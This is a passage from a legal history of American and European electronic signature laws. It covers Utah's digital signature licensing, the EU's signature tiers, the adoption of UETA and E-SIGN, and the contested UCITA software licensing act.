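Utah's officials expected the licensing system to be ready by summer 1996, but Digital Signature Trust did not receive the first licence until 19 November 1997. According to American Banker's *Notaries in Cyberspace*, Utah apparently hoped to attract certification authorities as Delaware attracts corporations. Even the first licensee planned to work mainly with wholesale customers in closed systems, where the parties already had contracts with each other.

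Winn estimated that in early 2001 the number of internet contracts made in reliance on digital signature certificates was trivially small, and perhaps zero excluding pilot projects. According to a trade report that Winn cites, VeriSign, a leading supplier, had since 1998 installed more than 25,000 certificates on financial institutions' servers, where they protect connections to a website, but only about 345 for clients.

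In 2000 Utah enacted UETA, the technology-neutral uniform act, but left its older Digital Signature Act in force. Utah Legislature's *S.B. 76* also ended the requirement that the state's own agency act as a certification authority. People in Utah could use either law until the state repealed the Digital Signature Act in 2006. The repeal bill, Utah Legislature's *S.B. 20*, also amended 12 other sections of the state code, including some on notaries and controlled drugs. The National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20* reports that the act failed because it conflicted with the technology-neutral laws of 2000 and because public-key signatures had not caught on in the state.

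Washington's act lasted longer, although a bill to replace it with the uniform act died in committee in 2012. When the secretary of state asked the legislature to repeal Washington's act in 2019, no licensed authorities remained and there had been no activity for three years, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report HB 1908* (2019). The House voted 97–0 for repeal and the Senate 47–0, and Washington adopted the uniform act the following year. DLA Piper's *With Illinois's adoption of UETA, United States near full adoption* (2021) reports that Illinois repealed its own law on 25 June 2021 in the bill that enacted the uniform act. The Illinois repeal is weaker evidence of disuse, because the state was replacing its whole electronic commerce statute, including the part that recognised ordinary electronic signatures.

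### Europe's tiers

The European Union faced the same choice and in December 1999 adopted the Electronic Signatures Directive, which each member state had to carry out through its own legislation. The directive set up three levels of signature. Courts could not reject a signature at the lowest level solely because it was electronic. An "advanced" signature had to identify the signer, be linked uniquely to that person, remain under the signer's sole control and reveal any later change to the document. An advanced signature had the same legal effect as a handwritten one if it was also made with a secure device, such as a smart card, and backed by a certificate that met set standards. Lawyers called this top level the qualified signature.

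The directive named no cryptographic method, but in practice its top level meant public-key technology. While the directive was still a proposal, Winn and Pullen (1999) warned in *Despatches from the Front* that differing American and European rules could force companies to build their systems to incompatible legal standards.

The directive also divided risk differently from Utah's act. A provider of qualified certificates was liable to anyone who reasonably relied on an inaccurate one, unless the provider proved it had not been negligent. Providers could still limit the value of transactions for which people could use a certificate.

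In March 2006 the European Commission reported that the market for advanced and qualified signatures had grown much more slowly than expected. It thought the main reason was economic. Banks had little incentive to give customers signatures that would also work with other companies, and online banking already used passwords and one-time codes. The Commission also blamed incompatible systems and the complexity of the technology.

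In 2014 the EU adopted a regulation, eIDAS, that replaced the directive in July 2016. As a regulation, it applies in every member state without separate national statutes. It kept all three levels of signature, including the privileged tier that American states were abandoning, and required each country to recognise qualified signatures based on certificates from the others. To make qualified signatures easier to use, it also let a provider hold the signer's private key on a secure server, so that a person could sign from a phone without a card reader.

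### Why so few people used them

Rigidity is the obvious explanation, and there is some evidence for it. FindLaw's *Public Key Infrastructures and “Digital Signature” Legislation* noted that engineers had designed newer kinds of certificate that the statutes might not accommodate. The federal electronic signature law of 2000 then overrode some state laws that favoured one technology. *Washington's Electronic Signature Act*, a law review comment written before the state repealed its act, argued that the federal law had displaced it.

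The rigidity of laws tied to one technology explains their repeal better than it explains why so few people used digital signatures. Utah's act never prohibited other kinds of signature, and its official commentary said that they could be valid under other law. If such statutes had been the obstacle, digital signatures should have done well in the many states without them, but Winn found hardly any contracts that relied on digital signatures anywhere in open internet commerce. Europe's more neutral wording did not produce a thriving market either.

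Weak demand fits the evidence better. In American law a signature depends on intent, and Towle notes in *E-Signatures* that an X can be valid even though it does not identify the signer. Many contracts need no signature at all. Online shops mostly needed to be paid, and they could use the card companies' existing checks on billing addresses and suspicious purchases. Regular trading partners agreed in advance on how to identify each other. The same cryptography was very successful in Secure Sockets Layer, which encrypted the connection between a browser and a website, because shoppers did not have to do anything to use it.

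Digital signatures required much more of their users. Companies that had never dealt with each other would have had to standardise their internal rules on who could approve what before they could process certificates automatically. Winn also found that nobody had a workable business model for guaranteeing the contents of certificates to strangers. Few sellers accepted certificates, so customers had little use for them, which in turn gave sellers little reason to accept them. High prices may also have slowed adoption, but their effect cannot be separated from these difficulties without data on what certificates cost.

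Fear of liability explains less of the low use of certificates than the debates of the 1990s suggested. Utah protected certification authorities and exposed their customers to losses, while the EU put the burden of proof on the providers, and neither approach led to wide use. Uncapped losses did give well-informed consumers a good reason to prefer credit cards, but supporters of the Utah approach had worried mainly about the liability of the companies issuing certificates.

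Cheaper ways to sign further hurt the certificate companies after the federal law took effect in October 2000. A representative of Digital Signature Trust told BizWest (2000) that under that law a signature could be "pressing the number nine on my phone". The company was selling security that the law did not require. But Winn's count came only months later, so certificate-based signatures had already failed to catch on before Congress gave the cheaper ones nationwide recognition.

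Higher-assurance signatures found users where one institution could overcome the network problem. From 1996 American energy regulators ran a system for reserving capacity on power lines that used digital certificates to identify the companies entitled to take part. American Banker's *Digital Signature Wins VA Contract* reported a plan to distribute 80,000 certificates to military veterans applying for benefits online. Estonia went further, and since 2002 has issued identity cards with a signing certificate. The card is compulsory for residents, and public agencies and banks accept its signatures. These cases support the defenders of stronger signatures, but in each one a government decided who would receive certificates or where people could use them.

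The EU is now trying to extend that approach to all its members. Under a 2024 amendment to the 2014 regulation, each country must offer at least one digital identity wallet, a phone app for proving identity and storing official documents, by the end of 2026. The wallets must let people make qualified signatures for free, although countries may limit the free service to non-professional use. But companies that can already close a sale with a click will still have to decide whether a stronger signature is worth asking for.

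## The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, 1996 to 2021

While Utah was waiting for its first licensed certification authority, the ULC started on an act that would require no licences and favour no technology. Its committees took up the subject in August 1996, when they considered several states' digital signature laws and a proposal from the ABA's business lawyers. The drafting committee began work in 1997. Gabriel, a member of that committee, lists its chosen principles in *The New United States Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000) as freedom of contract, technology neutrality, minimalism and avoidance of regulation. The commissioners approved the act on 29 July 1999.

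The drafters faced many existing laws that required paper. Under the Statute of Frauds, which goes back to an English act of 1677, courts refuse to enforce certain contracts, such as sales of goods for $500 or more, without a signed writing. *E-Sign versus State Electronic Signature Laws* (Smart 2001) collects cases showing that American judges had long disagreed about what counts as a writing. A New Hampshire court accepted a telegraph message in 1869, but a Vermont court rejected one in 1979. Courts also split over faxes and tape recordings. Other laws required people to keep paper records. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston had counted more than 2,500 state laws on keeping cancelled cheques, and banks could not go fully electronic while their customers had to store the originals. The drafters wrote one general rule for all such laws instead of amending each of them.

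### Recognition, and the agreement it depends on

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) has 21 sections, with the general rule in section 7. That section applies the core provision of UNCITRAL's Model Law to records, signatures and contracts, so none of them can lose legal effect solely because it is electronic. Where another law requires a writing or a signature, an electronic one satisfies the requirement. A voice on an answering machine can count as an electronic signature if the speaker intends to sign.

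An example from the official comments shows how little else the rule changes. A emails B an offer to buy widgets for delivery next Tuesday, and B accepts by email. The emails count as signed writings, but the contract is unenforceable because sales law also requires the writing to state a quantity. If A had offered to buy 100 widgets for $1,000, the contract would have been enforceable. Ordinary sales law decides both cases, and the act only prevents either party from objecting that the messages were not on paper.

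The act applies only if both parties have agreed to deal electronically. This doesn't require a formal contract, because courts can infer the agreement from conduct. Someone who orders a book from an online shop has agreed to receive messages about that order electronically. Someone who hands out a business card with an email address may have agreed to receive business messages there. But a clause in the fine print of a paper form is unlikely to be enough if the customer has never dealt with the seller electronically. A carmaker could not rely on the act to notify buyers of a recall through a website they had never visited. Anyone who has agreed to one electronic transaction may refuse the next, and no contract can remove that right.

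Many consumer laws require a business to give customers information in writing. Under section 8, an electronic version is enough only if the customer can keep it. A business that prevents the recipient from printing or saving a record cannot enforce that record against the recipient. Requirements about type size, layout, prominence or delivery by post still apply. For example, if a law requires a notice to go by first-class mail, the sender may put it on a disc but must still post the disc.

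### What the drafters left out

The act covers business, commercial and governmental dealings between two or more people. It excludes wills and most of the UCC, whose articles on payments and secured loans raised separate problems. It does cover sales and leases of goods, because the drafters thought excluding them would "largely gut the purpose of this Act".

A task force reported in September 1998 on other areas that legislatures might want to keep on paper, including trusts, powers of attorney, land sales and consumer protection. The drafting committee excluded none of them, but it left a blank in section 3 where each state could list further laws to exempt, with a note explaining the arguments. A legislature could therefore satisfy a local objection without rejecting the act or rewriting its main provisions.

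The act's largest omission was contract law. It has no rule on which state's law governs a contract, or on whether a customer is bound by terms that appear only after payment. It doesn't license anyone or limit anyone's liability. The drafters called this approach "minimalist and procedural", and it kept them out of disputes that one side would have lost.

### Forgeries, mistakes and automated contracts

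Section 9 of the uniform act gives recipients less certainty than Utah's law did, because they may have to prove who signed. In the earlier example, a hacker copied Susan's private key, and Utah law presumed that the resulting signature was hers unless she proved otherwise. Under the uniform act, a signature is Susan's only "if it was the act of the person". The other party may use any evidence to show this, including evidence about a security procedure, but a match with her key creates no presumption. Once a court decides that the signature is hers, its legal effect depends on the circumstances, the parties' agreement and other law.

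The drafters thought electronic business needed its own rules on only a few subjects, and one was mistakes. Suppose a shopper wants 100 widgets but types 1,000. A human clerk might notice, but a program may ship the goods before the shopper can correct the order. Section 10 lets the shopper cancel if the program gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The shopper must promptly notify the seller, follow any reasonable instructions for returning or destroying the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. Someone who downloads a paid report by mistake probably cannot cancel, because seeing the information is already a benefit. Sellers can't exclude the rule by contract, but they can avoid it by showing a confirmation screen before the order goes through.

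The rule covers only an individual's own mistake in dealing with somebody else's program. If the program makes the mistake, the parties must normally rely on the general law of mistake. But if they agreed to use a security procedure that detects errors, a party that followed it can avoid the effect of an error that the other party would have caught by following it too.

Section 14 covers contracts formed using an "electronic agent", a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a person's review. For example, a carmaker's computer orders parts when stocks run low, and the supplier's computer confirms the order and arranges shipment. The two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. An individual can also form a contract with a program, such as by clicking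 a button they know will complete a purchase. Existing law determines the terms in both cases.

Contract law normally looks for an intention to be bound, and a program has none. In the official comments, the drafters attribute that intention to the people who program and use the machine. They treat an electronic agent as a tool, so whoever uses it is generally responsible for the results. They had in mind programs that follow preset instructions, but foresaw that artificial intelligence might produce programs that learn from experience and change their own instructions. They left it to courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if that happened.

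The Act is mostly procedural, but it also creates some new legal rights. These come from the shopper's right to cancel, the penalty for blocking printing, and section 16, which lets people create and transfer an electronic equivalent of a promissory note. Under section 15, a message counts as received once it enters a system that the recipient uses for such messages and can retrieve it from, even if nobody knows it has arrived. These few rules affect who wins a dispute, and most protect a party who could easily be caught out when dealing with a machine.

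### Consumer advocates' objections

Consumer advocates had doubts about the act before the commissioners voted on it. Kaner's *E-Commerce Provisions in the UCITA and UETA* (1999) compared drafts of the ULC's two electronic commerce acts from the customer's side. Kaner preferred UETA on nearly every point and called it "much less controversial" than UCITA, the software licensing act, but wanted several changes. The final text adopted them only in part.

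| Concern | Change that Kaner wanted | Final act |
|---|---|---|
| Laws that make consumers sign a particular term, so that they notice it | Comments telling courts to ask whether a click gives comparable notice | Separate signatures are still necessary but can be electronic; the comments mention courts' power to refuse unfair terms |
| Forged signatures | More of the risk on the businesses that choose the security procedures | No such rule; ordinary law decides |
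| Legal notices by email | In mass-market deals, no receipt until the recipient acknowledges the message | Receipt when the message enters the recipient's system |
| Mistakes in dealing with a program | A right to cancel for everyone, businesses included, unless the program offers a reasonable way to correct errors | A right for individuals only, if there is no opportunity to correct the error |

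Kaner emphasized the rule on notices most. Many people in 1999 checked their email irregularly, and an internet provider could lose a message or a spam filter could delete it before the customer saw it. The act would still treat the message as received. The requirement to agree to electronic dealings gives customers some protection, but someone buying online could easily agree without thinking about later notices.

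### The first enactments

California was the first state to adopt the act. Thelen Reid's *California Is First State In Nation To Adopt Electronic Contracting Law* reports that the governor signed the bill on 16 September 1999, seven weeks after the commissioners approved the text. In August, Consumers Union, an advocacy group, had circulated a memo asking whether the act was a "Consumer Nightmare or Opportunity". *Electronic Records and Signatures under the Federal E-Sign Legislation and the UETA* (Wittie and Winn, 2000) reports that consumer advocates persuaded the legislature to exempt many state laws and won changes to the text that made it harder for businesses to communicate electronically with consumers.

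North Carolina enacted the act in 2000 and added its own consumer provisions. The trade publication Inside Mortgage Finance complained that states with such non-standard provisions "threaten the future of online business". The complaint came from the lenders' side of the market, and lenders who work in many states have a particular interest in identical rules.

| Date | States that had enacted | Development |
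|---|---|---|
| 16 September 1999 | 1 | California enacts |
| 30 June 2000 | 18 | The president signs the federal E-SIGN Act; 11 more states are considering the uniform act |
| December 2000 | 23 | Bills are before six other legislatures |
| End of 2002 | About 40 | |
| 2009 | 47 | Georgia enacts |
| 2020 | 48 | Washington enacts |
| 25 June 2021 | 49 | Illinois enacts, leaving only New York |

Eighteen states adopted UETA in 11 months, before any federal law on the subject existed. The Uniform Sales Act had taken 41 years to be adopted by 34 states.

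### The federal act of 2000

Wittie and Winn report that the technology and financial services industries still worried that nationwide adoption would take too long. They also worried about different laws in major commercial states such as New York, and above all about amendments like California's. The industries asked Congress to pass a federal law based on the uniform act. Both scholars had observed the act's drafting, and Wittie had represented investment companies on the federal bill, so they were well placed to describe the industries' motives. DLA Piper's *Digital Transformation* (2025) also traces the federal law to states' changes to the uniform text.

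President Clinton signed the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN) on 30 June 2000, and most of it took effect on 1 October. Its main rule closely follows section 7 of the uniform act and applies to transactions in interstate or foreign commerce. E-SIGN also validates contracts made through electronic agents if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

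The main addition to the uniform act is a procedure for consumer consent, which applies when another law requires a business to give a consumer information in writing (U.S. Code, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, 2011). FindLaw's *Law Catches Up With E-Commerce* credits the procedure to consumer advocates, who argued during the hearings that people might overlook important disclosures that businesses sent electronically.

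1. The business tells the consumer about any right to receive paper, the right to withdraw consent, and the fees or other consequences of withdrawing. It also states what hardware and software the consumer will need.
2. The consumer consents electronically, or confirms consent electronically, in a way that reasonably shows that the consumer can open the documents.
3. If the business later changes its technology and the consumer may no longer be able to read the documents, it must explain the change, offer withdrawal without a fee and obtain consent again.

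A contract is not invalid merely because the business skipped the electronic confirmation, but the disclosure may not count as written. Congress also excluded some notices from the federal rule, including those about utility shut-offs, eviction or foreclosure, the end of health insurance, and dangerous products. These exclusions answer some of the objections to electronic notices, because someone who misses an email about a foreclosure could lose their home.

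### How a state could displace the federal rule

Congress allowed states to replace E-SIGN's main section, for purposes of state law, in two ways. A state could enact UETA as the commissioners approved it in 1999, or it could have another law that was consistent with E-SIGN and did not favour a particular technology. An alternative law passed after June 2000 also had to refer to E-SIGN. Lawyers call this reverse preemption because the federal law gives way to the state's. Two limits in the U.S. Code stop states from using UETA to bring paper back. Exemptions that a state adds in the blank UETA leaves for them have no effect where they conflict with E-SIGN, and a state may not get around E-SIGN by requiring delivery on paper.

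The clause lets a state that enacts the official text remove E-SIGN's consumer consent procedure for disclosures that state law requires, because the procedure is in the section that a state can displace. The procedure still applies to disclosures that federal law requires. Consumer advocates who had won the procedure in Congress might therefore have to ask for it again in each state legislature.

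Nobody was sure how far a state could amend the uniform act and still displace the federal rule. When Alaska considered the act, the bill file (Alaska State Legislature, 2003) included slides from the law firm Goodwin Procter that set out four possible readings. On the strictest, the state had to enact the official text or lose the exemption. In *The Federal Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act* (2000), the New Jersey Law Revision Commission thought that some amendments were safe if they were consistent with both acts. Patricia Fry, who had chaired the uniform act's drafting committee, believed that E-SIGN's limits on state agencies would still apply in states that enacted the uniform act, but the commission thought they would stop applying along with E-SIGN's main section.

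The clearest evidence that the clause changed minds comes from the New Jersey commission that advises the legislature on law reform. In November 1998 it recommended against an act of this kind, because a single new meaning for every "writing" and "signature" in state law seemed too broad. It preferred to amend a few specific statutes. In August 2000 it recommended the uniform act and urged the legislature to pass it before E-SIGN took effect in October. The commission wanted to restore the state's control over its own agencies, which E-SIGN might require to accept electronic records. It still did not need the act to make electronic signatures valid. New Jersey enacted the act in 2001.

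E-SIGN omits the uniform act's rules on who signed a record, when a message arrives, mistakes, evidence in court and most electronic promissory notes. Wittie and Winn thought these gaps also gave the remaining states an important incentive to enact the uniform act.

### The last states

Georgia had a statute that gave special status to a "secure electronic signature", which had to be unique to the signer and reveal later changes. It repealed that definition when it enacted the uniform act. The National Notary Association's *GA House Bill 126* counted Georgia as the 49th state or jurisdiction to adopt the act, including the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands, which left only Illinois, New York and Washington.

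Washington enacted the act in 2020 after the ULC requested the bill, according to the Washington State Legislature's *ESSB 6028 Synopsis as Enacted* (2020). The state had previously passed separate laws permitting electronic signatures in particular settings, and in 2019 it passed one confirming that records on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, were valid. The Washington State House of Representatives' *House Bill Analysis ESSB 6028* (2020) shows that the new act repealed the blockchain law. The ULC had advised states that the uniform act already covered such records and that special laws could undermine the act's technology neutrality.

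New York's Electronic Signatures and Records Act was already in force when Congress passed E-SIGN. It gives an electronic signature the same validity as a handwritten one, and DLA Piper notes that the state's courts have read it as fully consistent with the federal act. New York most likely kept its statute because it had little to gain from a new one. Its own law and E-SIGN together made electronic contracts enforceable, and E-SIGN's second route allowed states to keep a different law if it was compatible. New Yorkers do not get the uniform act's right to cancel an order mistyped into a seller's program, so they must rely on other law.

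### Why so many states enacted it

Most of the first 18 enactments came before E-SIGN became law, so the federal clause cannot have caused them. Some legislators may have anticipated the clause. Supporters in Congress had promoted the federal bill as a temporary measure until states could enact the uniform act. But a state that expected Congress to validate electronic signatures could equally have decided to wait.

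The clause also does not account for all the later enactments. Eleven states were already considering the act in June 2000. The legislatures of Texas, Montana, Nevada and several other states met regularly only in odd-numbered years, so 2001 was their first chance to pass it in a regular session. Enactments slowed after E-SIGN, from more than one and a half a month in the 11 months before it to less than half that rate over the next two and a half years.

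The clause probably mattered more by keeping enactments from stopping. Once E-SIGN made electronic signatures valid nationwide, states could get the uniform act's main benefit without passing anything. The clause gave them a reason to enact it anyway, because doing so was the simplest way to take back control of the subject, as New Jersey did. Nobody can measure this effect precisely, because no state faced E-SIGN without the clause. Even with the clause, Washington and Illinois took two decades to adopt the act.

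Business demand helps explain why the ULC wrote the act and why Congress used so much of it, but not which states acted first. South Dakota, Nebraska and Idaho were among the first 23 to enact it. Of the country's largest commercial states, Illinois enacted it last and New York never did. By contrast, Smythe had found that industrial states were more likely to enact the Uniform Sales Act. Part of the difference is that Illinois and New York had already passed general laws of their own. This explanation is limited, though, because by August 2000 every state except Massachusetts and Michigan had passed some law on electronic records or signatures. Utah and Iowa had substantial ones and still enacted the uniform act that year.

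The explanation that best fits the act's rapid early adoption is that no opponent was determined to defeat it. The act took nothing from any established industry, and people who disliked electronic dealings could refuse them. Consumer groups were organised and had serious objections, but in California they sought exemptions and amendments, which the legislature could grant and still pass the bill. Industry demand alone was not enough for rapid adoption, since the software licensing act also had industry backing but met far more resistance.

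Accommodating the objectors made the law less uniform. DLA Piper still advises companies to check California's long list of exemptions before relying on an electronic record there. A company that sells to consumers nationwide must also follow New York's separate statute and E-SIGN's consent procedure for federal disclosures.

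## The failure of the uniform software licensing act, 1995 to 2003

UCITA, the software licensing act, dealt with many of the questions that UETA's drafters had avoided. It set rules for terms that a buyer sees only after paying, which state's law and courts would govern a dispute, product quality, and what a seller could do if a customer broke the contract. It applied to software, computer games, online databases and other electronic information. By the end of 2000, 23 states had enacted UETA, but only Virginia and Maryland had enacted UCITA, and no other state did so later.

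### From Article 2B to a separate act

In the 1990s most American courts treated packaged software as goods and applied Article 2 of the UCC, which governs sales. Software companies thought it suited them badly because they usually sell permission to use a copy of a program, within limits set by a licence, rather than ownership of the copy. ACC, an association of companies' in-house lawyers, traces the idea of a new law to scholars and developers who feared that products so easy to copy had too little protection. It adds that copyright law already prohibited the copying.

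O'Rourke recalls in *The ALI's Principles of Software Contracting* that the early debate was about where to put the new rules. One option was a "hub and spoke" code, with general contract rules at the centre and separate rules for sales, leases and licences. The drafters chose a separate article, 2B, and in 1995 a joint committee of the ULC and the ALI began meeting to write it. The fullest account of its meetings is *Software Engineering and UCITA* (2000) by Kaner, a lawyer and software engineer who opposed the draft and attended every meeting from February 1996. Kaner describes a debate that polarised early and became bitter. Stephen Chow, a Massachusetts commissioner on the committee, told Kaner that the drafters had settled the fundamentals by 1992.

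Meanwhile the courts were moving towards the publishers' position. ProCD had spent more than $10 million compiling telephone listings, which it sold on disc to businesses and, at a much lower price, to the public. The cheaper box carried a notice that a licence inside restricted use of the product. A customer named Zeidenberg ignored the licence's ban on commercial use and put the listings on a website for a fee. In 1996 a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced the licence, although he could read it only after paying. UCITA adopted this rule, which Kobayashi and Ribstein thought efficient. In January 1997 a lawyer who attended the drafting meetings told Washington Technology (1997) that the project was "very much on a fast track".

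In 1997 the ALI's members passed a resolution that would have required substantial changes to the draft's treatment of intellectual property. The committee responded by adding a section under which federal law overrides the act where the two conflict, which the US Constitution already provides. In 1998 the members passed another resolution, calling for "fundamental revision" of the rules on how customers agree to standard forms. Geoffrey Hazard, the ALI's director, told the committee that fixed terms disclosed after a sale were far from traditional ideas of contract. An anonymous attack on Hazard circulated at the meeting the next morning, according to Kaner, and the committee did not make the revisions.

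On 7 April 1999 the ALI and the ULC announced that Article 2B would not become part of the UCC. They had never before split over a UCC project. The ULC could continue without the ALI only by issuing a separate act, which it renamed UCITA. The three ALI members of the drafting committee refused to join the new committee. The act therefore lost the benefit of the ALI's reputation as well as its place in the UCC.

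According to Braucher (2000), in *The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA)*, the ULC's president conceded in July that the act had flaws and urged the commissioners to approve it as a "field test" in the legislatures. In *UCITA*, Nimmer (2000), the act's reporter, describes the vote in favour as overwhelming.

### A purchase under the act

Suppose Nora, who lives in Iowa, pays $60 in a shop for a program to manage her household accounts. The publisher is in Maryland. She first sees the licence when she installs the program at home, where it appears on the screen with a button marked "I agree". This example applies the official text of the *Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act* as it stood before the 2002 amendments.

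Nora can refuse the terms and return the program, and she is then entitled to her $60 and the reasonable cost of sending it back. If she had to install the program to read the licence, and removing it does not restore her computer, the publisher must also pay for the repair. With $5 for postage and $40 for the repair, she would receive $105. But if she clicks the button to accept, the licence binds her whether or not she read or understood it, except for any terms a court finds unenforceable.

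Courts had disagreed about terms that customers saw only after paying. According to Kaner's *Closing Notes on UCITA* (1999), some had let customers reject significant new terms and keep the product, while others had only let them return it for a refund. Braucher, a law professor who followed the drafting, objected that people who have paid and taken a product home are already committed to it. Shoppers and journalists cannot compare terms that publishers withhold until after the sale. Consumer advocates wanted online sellers to show their terms before payment. The act did not require this, but it assured sellers who did so that they would be treated as having given customers a proper opportunity to review the terms.

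If the program then scrambles a year of Nora's records, what she can claim depends on the licence. UCITA kept Article 2's implied warranty that a product is as good as ordinary products of its type, and made clear that advertising could create a warranty. But it let the publisher disclaim the implied warranty and limit her to a remedy such as a replacement disc. Under Article 2, a buyer may be able to claim wider losses if the replacement also fails. Braucher objected that a standard clause excluding those losses would still be enforceable under UCITA, and that publishers had no duty to disclose defects they knew about. Nimmer replied that concealing a serious known defect could be fraud under existing law, and that nobody could write complex software without errors.

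Suppose the licence also names Maryland's law and Maryland's courts. The choice of law could not take away consumer rights that contracts cannot change, but which state's rights Nora kept depended on how she got the program. Because she took delivery of a disc in Iowa, she would keep Iowa's. If she had downloaded the program, the act would have applied the law of the publisher's state, and she would have lost Iowa's protections.

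A clause choosing which courts would hear disputes was valid unless it was "unreasonable and unjust", so Nora would have to prove both. A lawsuit in Maryland would cost far more than a $60 program is worth. Nimmer defended these rules by arguing that an online seller cannot comply with the law of every state and country, and that the US Supreme Court already used the same test to decide whether to enforce clauses choosing a court.

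Publishers also wanted to control what customers did with their copies. Nora's licence could forbid her to sell or give away the program if the clause was conspicuous. Braucher pointed out that a clause could count as conspicuous even if she first saw it after paying. Kaner argued that the act also made bans on publishing reviews and on reverse engineering (taking a program apart to learn how it works) presumptively enforceable against ordinary buyers. In 1999 PC Magazine had dropped a comparison of databases because Oracle's licence required the company's permission to publish test results, and Oracle refused. Oracle's database was not a mass-market product, but Kaner feared that UCITA would bring such clauses into the mass market.

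Under the act, a court could refuse to enforce a term if a "fundamental public policy" clearly outweighed the interest in enforcing it. Nimmer thought this added to customers' rights, because no other contract statute had such a rule. A ban on comment might be reasonable in one deal and wrong in another, so a fixed list of prohibited terms would not work. Kaner expected courts to eventually strike down bans on reviews, but only after several expensive cases, and thought journalists and engineers would be cautious in the meantime.

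The 1999 text allowed a publisher that cancelled a licence to disable the software remotely, subject to notice and other restrictions. Lawyers called this electronic self-help. In August 2000 the ULC prohibited it in mass-market sales. Kaner objected to it mainly on security grounds. A program that obeys a shutdown message from its publisher may also obey one from a hacker or a former employee, even if the publisher has promised never to send one. Kaner and Sharon Roberts, who represented independent computer consultants, had proposed banning self-help and giving publishers a right to obtain a court order and recover their legal fees. A separate section allowed automatic limits, such as a program that stops working when its licence period ends. Braucher suspected that vendors might use that section to get around the mass-market ban.

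Nora had these protections because she was buying for her household. A dentist who paid $3,000 for a program to run her practice might have fewer, because the act's definition of a mass-market sale covered business purchases only if the product was for the general public and the buyer got it on ordinary retail terms. Article 2 made no such distinction.

| Situation | Nora's household program | The dentist's program |
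|---|---|---|
| The customer rejects the licence on first seeing it | Refund, postage and the cost of restoring the computer | No right to the extra payments |
| The licence contradicts something the seller expressly agreed | The agreed promise prevails | The licence apparently prevails, on Kaner's reading |
| A quick inspection finds a small departure from the contract | She may reject the program | No general right to reject it for that reason |
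| The publisher wants to disable the program remotely for breach | Forbidden from August 2000 | Allowed if the dentist specifically agreed to it |

Supporters described the mass-market rules as extending consumer-style protection to small businesses for the first time. Kaner replied that every customer had already had most of these rights under Article 2, and that UCITA kept them for some customers and removed them for others. That criticism helps explain why so many businesses opposed the act.

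### Contracts made by electronic agents

Both acts of 1999 recognised contracts made by electronic agents. UETA left the terms of those contracts to other law, while UCITA also specified how a program could accept a set of terms. For example, a company's program searching for market reports might order one for $200 from a seller's program, under terms that allow five people to read the report.

1. The seller must present the terms so that a "reasonably configured" program could react to them. A standard data field would probably be enough, while a scanned picture of the text might not be.
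2. If the buyer's program goes ahead in a way that indicates acceptance, it has agreed to the limit of five readers.
3. The company is responsible for what its chosen program did, even if no employee knew about the purchase or the limit.
4. If the company denies that the program was its own, the seller must prove that it was.
5. A court may grant relief if the contract resulted from fraud, "electronic mistake, or the like".

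A different rule applied when a person dealt with a program. Someone who added a condition to an order could not rely on it if they had reason to know the program could not respond to it.

These rules put the risk of a badly configured program mainly on its user. They protected the user against terms that no sensible program could read, but not against the program's failure to notice readable ones. The act did not define reasonable configuration or electronic mistake, so courts would have had to define both. Nimmer expected consumers to benefit from such programs by using them to search the whole internet for better prices and terms. None of the 12 main problems that Braucher listed concerned the rules on electronic agents.

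### The case for the act

Nimmer argued that contract law should support commerce and leave most terms to the parties. Rules about physical goods gave poor guidance on questions such as whether a customer owns a copy, how long a licence lasts, or what an online database must provide. State laws also differed on these questions, which raised costs for companies that sold nationwide. *An Economic Assessment of UCITA*, a paper that favoured adoption, predicted savings on legal research, negotiation and lawsuits, with only small costs. It noted that states had written no specialised law for retail software in two decades.

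Supporters also denied that the act invented new practices. Ring (2001), who had chaired the drafting committee, pointed out in *An Overview of the Virginia UCITA* that owners of patents, trade secrets and films had always licensed them, and that software companies had done so from the start. Licences could benefit customers too. ProCD could offer the public a low price only if it could stop businesses from using the cheap version, and Nimmer noted that many licences gave customers more rights to use a program than an ordinary sale would have.

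The price argument is a good reason to enforce limits on use, but it does not require publishers to withhold their terms until after payment. ProCD could have offered its full licence to anyone who asked. It was also unclear whether the industry needed a new statute. Nimmer urged the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) not to regulate software contracts, arguing that the industry had achieved unprecedented growth in a free market, but that growth had happened without UCITA.

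The act's supporters included the Business Software Alliance and the Software and Information Industry Association, the main trade groups for software publishers. Others were the legal publishers West and Lexis, Compaq, DaimlerChrysler, Dun & Bradstreet and the American Stock Exchange. Car and computer makers had an interest because their products contained software, and the act let some sellers apply its rules to an entire sale that combined software with other goods.

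### The opposition

Braucher's and Kaner's papers identify most of the organised opponents, and later reports by the American Library Association (ALA) add others.

| Group | Numbers and examples |
|---|---|
| State attorneys general | 24 in July 1999, with the head of Georgia's consumer agency; 32 from states and two from territories by November 2001 |
| FTC staff | Critical letters in October 1998 and July 1999 |
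| Law professors | 45 in contract and commercial law; 50 in intellectual property |
| Corporate software buyers | The Society for Information Management, with about 2,700 member companies; Caterpillar and McDonald's |
| Insurers | John Hancock, Prudential and, later, a national association of independent insurers |
| Retailers | The retail trade federation and Circuit City |
| Libraries | The ALA and the Association of Research Libraries |
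| Consumer groups | Every consumer organisation that took a position |

Accounts that put the number of attorneys general at 25 in 1999 probably include the Georgia official, who was not an attorney general. The attorneys general complained that the act's official notes wrongly described it as balanced and as preserving basic consumer protection.

Librarians feared that bans on transferring copies would prevent them from accepting donated software and electronic books, or from selling old copies to raise money. Large companies could negotiate their own licences, but Kaner explained that the act would give them a worse starting point. Kobayashi and Ribstein pointed out that any one of a company's thousands of employees might click a button and accept terms the firm did not want.

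Parts of the software industry opposed the act along with software customers. Kaner reported that its opponents included professional societies of software developers and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which represented some hardware and software companies. By 2003 the main opposing coalition, Americans for Fair Electronic Commerce Transactions (AFFECT), had more than 60 members, including manufacturers, banks, retailers, libraries and consumer advocates.

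### Virginia, Maryland and the bomb shelters

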